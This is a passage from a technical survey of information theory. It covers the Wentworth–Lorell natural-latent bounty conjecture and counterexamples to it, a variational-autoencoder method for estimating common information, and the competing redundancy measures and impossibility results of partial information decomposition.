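*$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* uses the stochastic version of redundancy, so a latent Γ is an approximate redund if I(Γ;X₂|X₁) and I(Γ;X₁|X₂) are both at most ε. The conjecture is that, for any two observables and any ε, some latent Ω meets three conditions. The conditions involve a small constant c, and Wentworth and Lorell said 2 or 3 would be acceptable.

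1. Ω is itself an approximate redund, with both redundancy errors at most cε.
2. Ω screens the observables off from every approximate redund: I(X₁,X₂;Γ|Ω) ≤ cε for every Γ with errors of at most ε.
3. Ω is nearly a function of the observables: H(Ω|X₁,X₂) ≤ cε.

The screening condition excludes the constant whenever some redund is informative. In the example of the ten-bit string and its occasionally corrupted copy, the string is a redund with an error of 0.021 bits. A constant contains none of the string's 10 bits of information.

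A copy of X₁ is a function of the observables, and it always meets the screening condition because someone who knows X₁ can learn at most ε bits about Γ from X₂. Its only redundancy error is H(X₁|X₂), so it solves the problem whenever H(X₁|X₂) is at most cε, as it is for the ten-bit string. The problem is difficult when both observables contain a lot of private information, because Ω then has to leave this information out without losing anything that a redund could contain.

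A proof would also have settled whether a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one. A stochastic natural latent is a redund, so Ω would contain nearly all of the latent's information about the observables, including the information that makes it a mediator. Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, has since proved the implication with a different method that does not produce a largest redund.

### Why joining all the redunds fails

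Joining all the exact redunds into one list gives the largest exact redund, but with approximate redunds the errors can add up. If each of 100 redunds has 0.01 bits of entropy given X₁, the whole list may have as much as 1 bit.

Noise also adds up when redunds are combined. One redund might be the block label with a die roll attached, and another the same label with a different die roll. A list of all such redunds contains any number of die rolls, so it is far from being a function of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell gave this growth in noise as a reason the construction needs modifying. Keeping only what the list implies about the observables would remove the die rolls, but not private information taken from the observables themselves.

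The combined error can be smaller than the sum of the individual errors. All ten bits of the ten-bit string together have only about 3.5 times the error of one bit, because a single corruption usually damages several bits at once. The worst case is when the redunds fail independently.

### Many copies of a noisy pair

A commenter on the bounty post used independent failures to construct a counterexample. It starts from a binary symmetric pair, consisting of a fair bit and a copy that is wrong with probability p. The bit has a redundancy error of h(p), the entropy of the flip. With n independent pairs, X₁ consists of the n original bits and X₂ of the n copies. Each original bit is an approximate redund at ε = h(p). A latent that keeps all n of them has a redundancy error of n·h(p), which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε for large enough n.

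With p = 0.01, for example, ε is 0.081 bits. If c = 3, Ω may have a redundancy error of up to 0.242 bits, but keeping four bits gives an error of 0.323 bits.

However, Ω could contain blurred versions of the bits, because the screening condition allows up to cε of uncertainty about each one. The commenter did not prove that blurring fails, which would require showing that removing private information from Ω always removes shared information too, at a rate that does not level off. The commenter thought this was intuitively obvious but possibly annoying to prove. In the example with p = 0.01, flipping each stored bit 4% of the time uses up the uncertainty that c = 3 allows and lowers the redundancy error each pair adds from 0.081 to 0.041 bits. Six pairs are then enough to exceed the limit. A different kind of blurring might lower the error further.

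No kind of blurring works for every n, and the proof is short. Because the pairs are independent, the redundancy error of Ω over all of them is at least the sum of its errors over the individual pairs:

I(Ω;X₁|X₂) ≥ Σⱼ I(Ω;X₁ⱼ|X₂ⱼ),

where X₁ⱼ and X₂ⱼ are the two bits of pair j. The same holds with X₁ and X₂ swapped. If both errors are at most cε, then for at least one pair the two errors add up to no more than 2cε/n, which approaches zero as n grows. All four combinations of bits are possible in each pair, so a latent with zero redundancy error over a pair contains no information about it. By continuity, a latent with an error close to zero contains very little. For large n, Ω therefore leaves almost a full bit of doubt about X₁ⱼ for that pair, but the screening condition allows only cε. This is a contradiction whenever cε is below 1 bit, and for any c a small enough p makes it so.

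The conjecture is therefore false as stated. The same argument rules out a looser bound of √ε, or any other bound that shrinks to zero with ε, because a small p and a large n would violate it.

### An erased string

In 2026, Grisha Pochuev posted another counterexample under the bounty, with a preprint and code. X₁ is a string of n random bits, and X₂ is a copy that is completely erased with probability ε. Each bit is a redund with an error of exactly ε, since X₂ leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about it when erased and none otherwise. The whole string has an error of nε. Pochuev claims that Ω must retain information about all n bits even when X₂ is blank, so its error must be of order nε.

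This claim requires a very small ε as well as a large n. A copy of X₂ also screens off every redund, and its redundancy error is h(ε) however long the string is. At ε = 0.01, that is only about eight times ε, so the example does not rule out c = 9. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the ratio is about 21, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. For any fixed c, one can choose n well above c and then make ε small enough that leaving bits out after an erasure adds too much error. The example therefore rules out every fixed multiple of ε, as Pochuev claims, but not a bound such as h(ε). The many noisy pairs rule out that bound as well.

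In October 2026 the post still offered $500, and Wentworth and Lorell had not replied to Pochuev there. The original total was $1,000, but they halved it in August 2025 after claiming the companion bounty themselves with the proof that later failed. They had said they might pay part of the reward for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out any similar theorem.

### Judging error relative to shared information

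To save the idea, the commenter who proposed the noisy pairs suggested judging a redund by the fraction of its entropy that is shared information. A latent that keeps all n bits has n times the error of a single bit, but it also contains n times as much shared information. The fraction is

[ H(R) − H(R|X₁,X₂) − larger redundancy error of R ] / H(R).

The numerator is the entropy of R without its noise and private information. At p = 0.01, a single bit scores 0.919, and so do all n bits together. An unrelated one-in-a-million event scores zero because all its entropy is noise. The block label with a die roll attached scores only 0.28 because of the die. The commenter therefore mentioned a variant that subtracts the noise from the denominator too, which raises this score to 1.

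A relative threshold for redunds also requires a relative threshold for screening. Suppose X₁ and X₂ share a string of 1,000 bits, and X₁ has another 1,000 private bits. If a redund must score at least 99%, a latent containing the shared string and any ten of the private bits qualifies. No qualifying latent can contain all the private bits, so any candidate for the largest redund will miss up to ten bits of some other redund. This loss is small relative to the 1,000 shared bits, but not in absolute terms.

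The commenter did not prove a theorem for the relative version, and suspected that a largest redund exists only for observables with a suitable structure, such as a sparse hierarchy. In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, the same commenter outlined a numerical test, which would train a function Ω to have as much entropy as possible within fixed limits on redundancy error and noise, then train other redunds to overlap with Ω as little as possible, and check whether Ω still screens them off. Ω should fail this test on many independent noisy pairs, because it can retain only limited information and the other redunds can use the pairs it leaves out.

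### A neural network that separates common from unique information

In the exact case, finding the largest redund only requires tracing the connected components of a graph. That is impractical for photographs, since nobody can list all possible images or which pairs of them can occur together. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022) developed a method that needs only samples in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*. They knew of no earlier method that could approximate the Gács–Körner common information from high-dimensional data.

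A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an input into a probability distribution over a short code, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the input from a code drawn from that distribution. Training reduces the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on the amount of information in the code. The penalty is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior.

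Kleinman and colleagues train one encoder for each of two views, such as two images of the same scene. Each encoder produces a common code and a unique code. The loss has four parts:

reconstruction error + λ × (disagreement between the common codes) + β_c × (information in the common codes) + β_u × (information in the unique codes).

The disagreement is the KL divergence between the distributions that the two encoders assign to the common code. If it is zero, each view gives the same distribution over the code, which is the exact stochastic redundancy condition. Information that only one view contains raises the disagreement, so this term discourages the encoders from putting everything into the common codes. The unique codes have no disagreement term, but the experiments use β_u = 10 and β_c = 0.1, so information in the unique codes is penalized a hundred times more heavily. Shared information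 therefore adds least to the loss when it is in the common code. During training, the decoder receives a common code from one encoder or the other at random, so both encoders must produce usable ones.

The main tests used images with known factors. In a modified version of the 3dshapes dataset, both views show an object of the same scale and shape from the same angle, while the colours of the floor, wall and object vary independently. After training, Kleinman and colleagues measured how well a classifier could predict each factor from each code, which gives a lower bound on the information in that code. The results, in bits, were:

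| Factor | Shared by both views | Entropy | In common code | In unique code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor colour | No | 3.32 | −0.01 | 3.31 |
| Wall colour | No | 3.32 | −0.02 | 3.31 |
| Object colour | No | 3.32 | −0.03 | 3.31 |
| Scale | Yes | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | Yes | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Angle | Yes | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |

The small negative values come from overfitting in the classifier. The common code contained at least 8.5 of the 8.9 shared bits and practically nothing about the colours. On dsprites, a dataset of two-dimensional shapes, the separation was also clean, but the amounts were less accurate. The classifier recovered only 2.88 of the 5.32 bits in the shared angle.

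These measurements require knowing the true factors. When those are unknown, one can use the information penalty as an estimate, but for the 3dshapes common code this estimate was 15.0 bits instead of 8.9. Kleinman and colleagues note that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true common information.

Two further tests used less controlled views. In the first, each pair consisted of two handwritten images of the same digit, rotated by different amounts. The common code mostly captured the digit, and the unique code captured its rotation and thickness. A contrastive method, which learns only what the views share, retained the digit but no usable information about the rotation. In the second test, which used short synthetic videos, the estimated common information between two frames generally fell as the frames got further apart.

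Kleinman and colleagues also proved that their method recovers the common part, but the theorem assumes networks that can represent any function, no penalty on the common code and β_u below 1. The experiments used different settings. The main test data were built to have an exact common part, which noisy data usually lack. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives an example of such noisy data, a fair bit and a copy that is replaced by a fresh random bit 1% of the time.

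For such a pair, the network's result depends on λ. Suppose the common codes for 0 and 1 are bell curves four standard deviations apart, so the KL divergence is about 11.5 bits when the views mismatch. Mismatches occur 0.5% of the time, so with λ = 0.1 the average penalty is only about 0.006 bits. Storing the bit reduces the reconstruction error by far more, so the network would probably treat it as common. The bit would be a useful approximate redund, but the network's estimate would not be the Gács–Körner common information.

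Another approach sets the permitted error explicitly. Salamatian, Cohen and Médard (2020), whose definition Kleinman and colleagues discuss, look for the function of X₁ with the most entropy among those that satisfy H(f(X₁)|X₂) ≤ δ. This avoids the false conjecture because it does not require f(X₁) to contain the other redunds. With many noisy pairs and δ = h(p), f(X₁) cannot contain all the individual bits. Salamatian and colleagues found the optimisation difficult to carry out.

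### Resampling the observables

Wentworth and Lorell construct a candidate natural latent without a search. For each observable Xᵢ, they draw a new value Xᵢ′ from the distribution of Xᵢ given all the other observables. The candidate, X′, is the list of all the new values. In their failed 2025 proof, they resampled a latent instead.

Suppose the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die. To get X₁′, we use the other two batches to infer a distribution over the die's bias, draw a bias from it, and simulate 500 new rolls with that bias. The new batch reflects the die's bias but not the chance variation in the original rolls. Likewise, in the two-block table, each new value is a random draw from the correct block, so X′ reveals the block and nothing else about the observables.

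X′ has a useful property: a small redundancy error guarantees a small mediation error. With two observables, X₁′ has the same relationship to X₂ as X₁ does, so H(X₂|X₁′) = H(X₂|X₁). This gives

I(X₂;X′|X₁) = H(X₂|X₁′) − H(X₂|X₁,X′) ≥ H(X₂|X′) − H(X₂|X₁,X′) = I(X₁;X₂|X′).

The left-hand side is a redundancy error of X′ and the right-hand side is its mediation error.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved that, for three or more observables, X′ cannot be much worse than the best natural latent. If some latent has mediation error m and strong redundancy error r, measured stochastically, then the redundancy error of X′ is at most 9m + 7r. So if X′ has a large redundancy error, no good natural latent exists.

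They checked these results on a system of 24 noisy measurements of a quantity θ. θ follows a standard normal distribution, and each measurement adds independent noise with half its standard deviation. The errors, in bits, were:

| Latent | Mediation | Strong redundancy | Weak redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 2.139 | 0.0304 |
| X′ | 0.001 | 2.131 | 0.0301 |

X′ performed almost exactly as well as θ, although its construction used only the distribution of the measurements. Both fail strong redundancy because one measurement gives much less information about θ than 24 do. The theorem implies that any latent that mediates exactly in this system has a redundancy error of at least 2.131/7, or 0.30 bits. θ has about seven times that error, so the bound doesn't rule out a latent with a much smaller error. This was a spot check on one simple system, and it used the exact distribution, which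 an analyst with real data would first have to estimate.

Resampling does not generally find the largest redund. In the version of the two-block table where matching values are more likely, the block label is an exact redund with a mediation error of 0.189 bits. X′ also captures some of the dependence within the blocks, so its mediation error is lower, at 0.109 bits, but its redundancy error is higher, at 0.143 bits.

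### Tests on recorded variables and Gaussian data

Another test is to look for natural latents among variables already in a dataset. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest searching for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any one of them is then a stochastic natural latent over the other two. Three independent variables also meet this condition, so a useful search must require that the variables share substantial information. The next step would be to compute the deterministic constraint that links the three variables.

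For jointly normal data, recent work replaces the search with formulas. *Introduction Gaussian natural latents* notes that such data have no informative exact redund unless the distribution is degenerate, so only approximate latents are of interest. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* relies on Sula and Gastpar's Common Information Components Analysis. For two measurements, its trade-off between errors depends only on their correlation, so an analyst needs to estimate only that number. With 1,000 samples and a true correlation of 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.011.

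## How partial information decomposition measures redundancy

Partial information decomposition (PID) measures how much information several sources give about a chosen target variable Y, and how much of that information they have in common. A constant adds nothing to these amounts because it gives no information about any target. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced the method. In one of its illustrations, the target is a stimulus and the sources are the responses of different neurons. The aim is to separate the information a single neuron gives about the stimulus from the information only a combination of neurons gives.

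### Four parts and three equations

With two sources, Williams and Beer split the total information about the target, I(Y;X₁,X₂), into four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either source alone. Each source may also have unique information (U₁ or U₂), which the other lacks. Synergistic information (S) is available only from the two sources together. Three equations connect these parts to mutual information:

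I(Y;X₁) = R + U₁

I(Y;X₂) = R + U₂

I(Y;X₁,X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

In some cases these equations are enough. The following table shows three, with all values in bits. The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| Case | I(Y;X₁) | I(Y;X₂) | I(Y;X₁,X₂) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources are copies of a fair coin Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | R = 1 |
| X₁ is a copy of Y and X₂ is constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | U₁ = 1 |
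| Y is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | S = 1 |

In each case, only one solution has no negative parts. Usually there are many, because there are four unknowns and only three equations.

Two further examples show that the missing information matters, because they have the same mutual informations but seem to decompose differently. In both, each source alone gives 1 bit about the target, and the two together give 2 bits. In the first example, A, B and C are independent coin tosses. X₁ consists of A and B, X₂ consists of A and C, and the target consists of A and the exclusive-or of B and C. The natural answer is 1 redundant bit, because both sources contain A, and 1 synergistic bit, because only the two together reveal whether B and C differ. In the second example, X₁ and X₂ are independent coin tosses and the target is the pair (X₁, X₂), so each source seems to give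 1 unique bit.

No formula that uses only these three numbers can distinguish the two examples. Gomes and Figueiredo (2023) note in *Orders between Channels and Implications for Partial Information Decomposition* that classical information theory does not provide a unique decomposition, so one has to add assumptions. For two sources, defining any one of the four parts is enough to determine the other three. Most researchers define the redundant part, and their formulas are called redundancy measures.

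Before PID, a common tool was the co-information, I(Y;X₁) + I(Y;X₂) − I(Y;X₁,X₂). Substituting the three equations reduces it to R − S, which explains why co-information can be negative, a fact that had long puzzled researchers. Chicharro and Panzeri credit this result to Williams and Beer in their paper *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016). Co-information is −1 bit for the exclusive-or and zero for both of the last two examples, since it is zero whenever R equals S, whether or not both are zero.

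### The redundancy lattice and its axioms

With three sources, information can also be redundant between groups of sources. X₁ might provide information that X₂ and X₃ provide only together, which Williams and Beer write as {1}{23}. They leave out any collection in which one group contains another, because the larger group already provides all the information in the smaller one. This leaves 4 collections for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five.

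The collections form a lattice, ordered by how easily someone can obtain the information. One collection is below another if every group in the higher one contains some group in the lower one. For example, {1}{2} is below {1}{23}, since anyone who can learn something from X₂ can also learn it from X₂ and X₃ together. The lowest collection is {1}{2}{3}, for information that every source gives on its own, and the highest is {123}, for everything the three sources give jointly.

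A redundancy measure assigns each collection a cumulative number of bits. A collection's own part is its cumulative number minus the parts of all collections below it. The collections below {1}{23} are {1}{2}{3}, {1}{2} and {1}{3}.

If the target is the secret from the secret-sharing example, which takes two shares to recover, all 2.32 bits naturally belong at {12}{13}{23}. Johannes Rauh proposed that every redundancy measure should give the expected answer for such schemes, according to *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026).

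Williams and Beer also proposed three axioms for redundancy. With I∩ standing for any redundancy measure, Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, states them in roughly this form:

- **Symmetry:** the order of the sources does not matter.
- **Self-redundancy:** for a single source, I∩(X₁ → Y) = I(Y;X₁).
- **Monotonicity:** adding a source never increases redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source determines one that is already present.

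The axioms imply that redundancy cannot be negative and cannot exceed the information from the least informative source. Adding a constant as a source makes redundancy zero, because every other source determines the constant. Since adding a source never increases redundancy, it must have been at least zero before.

These limits still allow a wide range of redundancy values. If X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and Y = X₁ AND X₂, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, then each source provides 0.311 bits of information about Y, and both together provide 0.811. Any redundancy from 0 to 0.311 bits satisfies the limits. If Y is instead a copy of both bits, the range is from 0 to 1 bit.

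### Comparing amounts for each outcome

Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, considers each value of the target separately. The specific information that a source gives about the outcome Y = y is the average increase in the log probability of y when that outcome occurs:

I(Y=y;X) = Σ P(x|y) log₂( P(y|x) / P(y) ), summed over x.

I_min takes the smallest specific information for each outcome and averages over the outcomes:

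I_min = Σ P(y) minᵢ I(Y=y;Xᵢ), summed over y.

One of their examples is equivalent to a prize behind door A, B or C with equal probability. X₁ indicates whether the prize is behind B, and X₂ indicates whether it is behind C. If the prize is behind B, X₁ raises the probability of B from 1/3 to 1, which provides 1.585 bits. X₂ only rules out C, which raises the probability of B to 1/2 and provides 0.585 bits. The minimum is 0.585 bits for this door and for the other two, so I_min is 0.585 bits. X₁ and X₂ each provide 0.918 bits in total, which leaves 0.333 unique bits for each and 0.333 synergistic bits.

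Williams and Beer proved that I_min never produces a negative part, for any number of sources. Its main fault is that it compares how much information the sources give, regardless of whether they give the same information. When the target is a copy of two independent bits, each outcome has a probability of 1/4, and seeing either bit raises the probability of the actual outcome to 1/2. Both sources therefore give 1 bit about every outcome, and the redundancy under I_min is 1 bit, although one source reveals only the first bit of the target and the other only the second.

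The error can also occur when part of the information is shared. Kolchinsky considers three sources, (A, B), (A, C) and (A, D), made from four independent bits, with all three sources together as the target. Only A is common to them, but I_min gives a redundancy of 2 bits. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues also criticize I_min because it can fall when the target becomes more detailed. It seems odd that the sources should share less information when there is more to know about the target.

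### Requiring a variable that every source determines

Virgil Griffith and colleagues (2014) addressed the problem of content by requiring the redundant information to be an actual variable, Q:

I∧ = max I(Q;Y) over all Q with H(Q|Xᵢ) = 0 for every i.

Q must be an exact redund over the sources, so the best choice is their common part. In the example with four bits, the common part is A, and I∧ gives the expected 1 bit. For two independent bits, Q can only be a constant, so I∧ is zero for any target, including a copy of both bits or their AND.

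This requirement is too strict for noisy sources. Let X₁ be the coin, X₂ the clerk's record of it, and the target X₁ itself. The record gives 0.531 bits about the target, and X₁ determines the target, so all 0.531 bits should be redundant. But the two sources have no common part, so I∧ is zero. The three equations then give unique parts of 1 bit and 0.531 bits. These add up to 1.531 bits, but the total is only 1 bit, so the synergy is −0.531 bits. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (Kolchinsky, 2022) concludes that I∧ is not useful in practice, because it is zero for almost all joint distributions.

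Griffith and Tracey Ho later relaxed the requirement to I(Q;Y|Xᵢ) = 0, which means that Q must give no further information about the target to someone who already knows any one of the sources. For the AND gate, X₁ OR X₂ meets this requirement. If X₁ is 0, the target is 0, and if X₁ is 1, the OR is 1, so the OR doesn't help predict the target in either case. The same holds for X₂. The OR gives 0.123 bits about the target, which is the most that any Q meeting the requirement gives, and is therefore the value of the relaxed measure. Kolchinsky used this case to correct earlier claims, including one by Banerjee and Griffith, that the relaxed measure is zero whenever the sources are independent.

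### Comparing sources by how useful they are

In *Quantifying Unique Information* (2014), Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues proposed that X₁ has unique information about Y exactly when someone who sees X₁ can do better at some decision about Y than someone who sees X₂. How well someone can do with one source depends only on the joint distribution of that source and Y. They concluded from this that redundant and unique information should depend only on the joint distribution of X₁ and Y and the joint distribution of X₂ and Y.

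Their measure therefore considers all pairs of hypothetical sources, X₁′ and X₂′, that have these same joint distributions with Y. The pair that gives the least information about Y defines the union information, I∪:

I∪ = min I(Y;X₁′,X₂′)

R = I(Y;X₁) + I(Y;X₂) − I∪

The unique information in X₁ is I∪ − I(Y;X₂), and any information the actual sources give beyond I∪ is synergy. Griffith and Christof Koch independently defined the same measure of union information.

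For the AND gate, the two sources have identical relations to the target. Each is always 1 when Y = 1, and is 1 a third of the time when Y = 0. The hypothetical sources can therefore be copies of each other, in which case they together give only 0.311 bits about the target. So I∪ and R are both 0.311 bits, and synergy is 0.5 bits. When the target is a copy of two independent bits, each hypothetical source must equal its own bit of the target. Together they give 2 bits, so R is zero, which matches intuition.

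The redundancy formula's main limitation is that it only works for two sources. Some critics think it overestimates redundancy, because the minimisation can introduce correlations that the real sources do not have. In the AND gate, for example, the minimisation treats two independent coin tosses as if they were one. Liardi and colleagues also report an objection from Robin Ince, who found that in a broader class of games, unique information no longer depended only on the two joint distributions.

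Kolchinsky's measure combines the decision criterion with Griffith's search for a variable Q:

I≺ = max I(Q;Y) over all Q that are no more useful than any Xᵢ.

"No more useful" refers to the Blackwell order, named after the statistician David Blackwell. Q is below Xᵢ in this order if someone could reproduce the relation between Q and the target by adding noise to Xᵢ:

P(q|y) = Σ κᵢ(q|x) P(xᵢ = x|y), summed over x,

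where κᵢ describes the noise and does not depend on y. Blackwell's theorem states that this is possible exactly when Q never allows a better expected result than Xᵢ in any decision about Y. I≺ is therefore the most that someone could know about the target without having an advantage over a person who sees any one of the sources. It applies to any number of sources.

In the AND gate, the sources are equally useful, so Q can have the same relation to the target as either source, and I≺ is 0.311 bits. In the three-door example, a noisy version of the first report has the same distribution for doors A and C, and a noisy version of the second has the same distribution for A and B. Q must therefore have the same distribution for all three doors, so I≺ is zero.

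Kolchinsky defends the measure with a uniqueness theorem. The measure is the only one that satisfies the three basic axioms as well as a version of monotonicity that uses the Blackwell order and an existence axiom, which requires some variable Q to contain exactly the redundant information. *Partial Information Decomposition*, a 2024 paper on the same measure, describes the Blackwell order as arguably the most natural choice.

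The measure can change abruptly when the probabilities change slightly, although not if the target has only two values. It can also make parts of the decomposition negative under the original equations. For the three doors, R = 0 leaves each report with 0.918 bits of unique information, or 1.837 in total, but the prize's location has an entropy of only 1.585 bits, so the synergy would have to be −0.252 bits. Kolchinsky's program checks every corner of the set of possible solutions, so it only works well for small examples.

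### How the values compare

Kolchinsky calculated most of the values below, which are in bits. The row for the doors follows from the definitions. X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits in the first two rows, and X₂ is the clerk's record in the third.

| Target | I_min | I∧ | Bertschinger and colleagues | I≺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ AND X₂ | 0.311 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| X₁ + X₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
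| X₁, where X₂ is wrong one time in ten | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| A copy of two independent bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prize behind one of three doors | 0.585 | 0 | 0.252 | 0 |

Three of the four measures agree on the first three rows because one source is at least as useful as the other in each case, so all the information from the less useful source is redundant. The measures disagree when each source is better for some decisions.

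Other measures disagree even about the AND gate. In Kolchinsky's comparison, its redundancy is 0.082 bits under a measure by Ryan James and colleagues, 0.104 under one by Ince, and 0.561 under one by Conor Finn and Joseph Lizier. The last value exceeds the 0.311 bits that each source provides, so each source's unique part is −0.25 bits.

Measures of redundancy agree much more when the variables are jointly normal and the target is a single number. Liardi and colleagues report that I_min and the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues both reduce to the smaller of I(Y;X₁) and I(Y;X₂) in this case, and Kolchinsky shows that I≺ does too.

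### The identity axiom

The one redundant bit that I_min finds in a copy of two independent bits led Malte Harder, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani to propose a further axiom in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012). When the target is simply the pair of sources, their redundancy should equal their mutual information:

I∩(X₁;X₂ → (X₁,X₂)) = I(X₁;X₂).

This is the identity axiom. Harder and colleagues also used the geometry of probability distributions to construct a measure that satisfies it. Their measure keeps all four parts non-negative but only works for two sources. The measure from Bertschinger and colleagues also satisfies the axiom. In the door example, the two reports together identify the door, so the target is equivalent to the pair of reports. The reports' mutual information is 0.252 bits, the value in the table.

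Ince proposed a weaker version, independent identity, which requires only that redundancy be zero when the target is a copy of two independent sources. I∧ and I≺ satisfy this version but not the original.

### Three bits tied by parity

Even the weaker axiom causes a contradiction when there are three sources. Rauh and colleagues showed in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that no measure can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity axiom while keeping every part non-negative. Their counterexample uses two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, and their exclusive-or, X₃. The target is all three bits together, which have only 2 bits of entropy because any two determine the third.

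The argument has three steps:

1. Any two of the bits are independent, and together they are equivalent to the target. Independent identity therefore makes the redundancy between any two of them zero. By monotonicity, the redundancy among all three is zero as well.
2. X₂ and X₃ together determine X₁, so monotonicity implies that everything X₁ reveals about the target is redundant with what X₂ and X₃ reveal together. This is 1 bit. All collections below {1}{23} have zero redundancy, so the part for {1}{23} is 1 bit.
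3. By the same reasoning, the parts for {2}{13} and {3}{12} are also 1 bit each.

These three parts add up to 3 bits, but the sources give only 2 bits about the target, so some other part must be negative. Each pair of bits determines the target, so the cumulative redundancy for {12}{13}{23} is 2 bits. Subtracting the three parts below it leaves −1 bit.

I_min avoids the contradiction because it violates independent identity. It assigns 1 bit to {1}{2}{3}, 1 bit to {12}{13}{23}, and zero to every other part. These parts are non-negative and sum to the right total, but the first means that three pairwise independent bits all share a bit of information.

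### What the 2026 review found

Liardi and colleagues compared 19 redundancy measures and found no consensus about which is best. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure satisfied 16 properties, more than any other. Only three measures kept every part non-negative with three or more sources, and all three violated independent identity.

The review also clarified which assumptions cause the parity contradiction. Philip Matthias and colleagues had shown that it follows from symmetry, self-redundancy, independent identity, non-negative parts and invariance under relabelling, without monotonicity as a separate axiom. Invariance under relabelling means that renaming a variable's values does not affect the result, and the proof uses it to treat the target as a copy of just two of its three bits. Lyu and colleagues had claimed a stronger result that did not require non-negative parts, but Liardi and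 colleagues found that the Lyu proof assumed non-negativity without stating it.

Both groups independently derived a second impossibility result, which requires only two sources. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, under which the information about a pair of variables is the information about the first plus the information about the second given the first. Redundancy cannot obey such a rule without violating one of the three basic axioms. The proof uses two independent bits, X₁ and X₂, as sources. The target is the pair (X₁, Z), where Z is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂.

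Suppose we count the redundancy about Z first. Neither source alone gives any information about Z, so this is zero. Once we know Z, each source determines the other, so they have 1 bit of redundancy about X₁. If we instead start with X₁, the redundancy is zero because X₂ gives no information about it. Once we know X₁, it is a constant and gives no information about Z, so the remaining redundancy is also zero. The total is therefore 1 bit or 0, depending on the order of counting.

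For a target with several components, such as the joint future state of a system, adding up the redundancy about each component does not generally give the redundancy about the whole.

Liardi and colleagues also used an automatic theorem prover to work out which of 20 properties can hold together under the known theorems. If a measure satisfies the three basic axioms and covers only two sources, the chain rule is the only property it must give up. With more sources, it must also give up one of three things: non-negative parts, invariance under relabelling, or both identity axioms. Giving up invariance or the identity axioms also rules out a stronger form of symmetry, in which sources and target are interchangeable, but none of the 19 measures has that property.

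### How defenders of the measures respond

One response is to keep the parts non-negative and reject the identity axioms. *Decomposing and Tracing Mutual Information by Quantifying Reachable Decision Regions* does this with a measure that satisfies the three basic axioms. A related paper, *Non-Negative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, describes the approach as a repair of I_min. For each value of the target, the measure compares sources by the Blackwell order instead of taking the smallest amount of information. But when the target is a copy of two independent bits, each source is equally useful for betting on whether a given outcome has occurred, so the measure also finds 1 redundant bit.

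Finn and Lizier defend that answer. When an outcome occurs, each source rules out half of the probability, and even independent sources can rule out the same outcomes. If the possible outcomes are 00, 01, 10 and 11 and the true one is 00, both sources rule out 11. Finn and Lizier argue that the intuition behind independent identity depends on labels that should not matter, because renaming the outcomes A, B, C and D would leave no sign that the target has two separate components.

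Daniel Chicharro draws the opposite conclusion from the same conflict. He considers the composition of the target meaningful and would give up invariance under relabelling to keep independent identity. The parity argument then fails, because (X₁, X₂, X₃) is no longer interchangeable with (X₁, X₂). However, two descriptions of the same probabilities can then have different amounts of redundancy.

Another option is to accept negative parts as misinformation. When the clerk's record is wrong, it lowers the probability of the true result from 50% to 10%, which counts as −2.32 bits for that toss, although the record gives 0.531 bits on average. Measures that track individual outcomes, including Finn and Lizier's, can also satisfy the chain rule, because their totals need not be monotonic. But their averages can be hard to interpret. If the target is X₁ and X₂ is an unrelated coin toss, Finn and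 Lizier's measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, so X₂ has −1 bit of unique information about X₁.

Kolchinsky attributes the negative parts to the inclusion–exclusion principle, which holds that the size of two sets' union is the sum of their sizes minus their overlap. Because of this principle, setting the redundancy in the original equations also determines the synergy. He argues that information need not follow the principle and points out that the dimensions of vector spaces do not. For example, three different lines through the same point in a plane each have dimension 1, and any two overlap only in that point, which has dimension 0. Inclusion–exclusion would give them a combined dimension of 3, but the plane has only 2. The principle fails in the same way for the three bits tied by parity.

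He therefore defines redundancy and union information separately. His union information equals that of Bertschinger and colleagues, and synergy is any information the sources jointly provide beyond the union information. For the three doors, redundancy is zero, union information is 1.585 bits and synergy is zero, so the negative part disappears. However, the redundant, unique and synergistic parts no longer have to add up to the total information, although splitting the total into such parts was the original purpose of the decomposition.

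Liardi and colleagues suggest choosing a measure based on its intended use. The parts must be non-negative if they represent amounts of information that someone could transmit or use, but they can be negative if they describe how observations change beliefs, since beliefs can change in the wrong direction. For noisy data and small samples, they also recommend considering whether the measure is continuous, because a small error in the estimated probabilities can greatly change the result of a discontinuous measure. They classify I_min and the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues as continuous, and I∧ and I≺ as discontinuous.

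## The redundancy condition in the terms of partial information decomposition

*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* counts information as redundant only if each source provides it on its own. The redundancy condition makes the same demand of a latent. The two ideas become directly comparable when the latent is the target of a PID and the observables are the sources. Subtracting the PID equation for one observable from the equation for both gives

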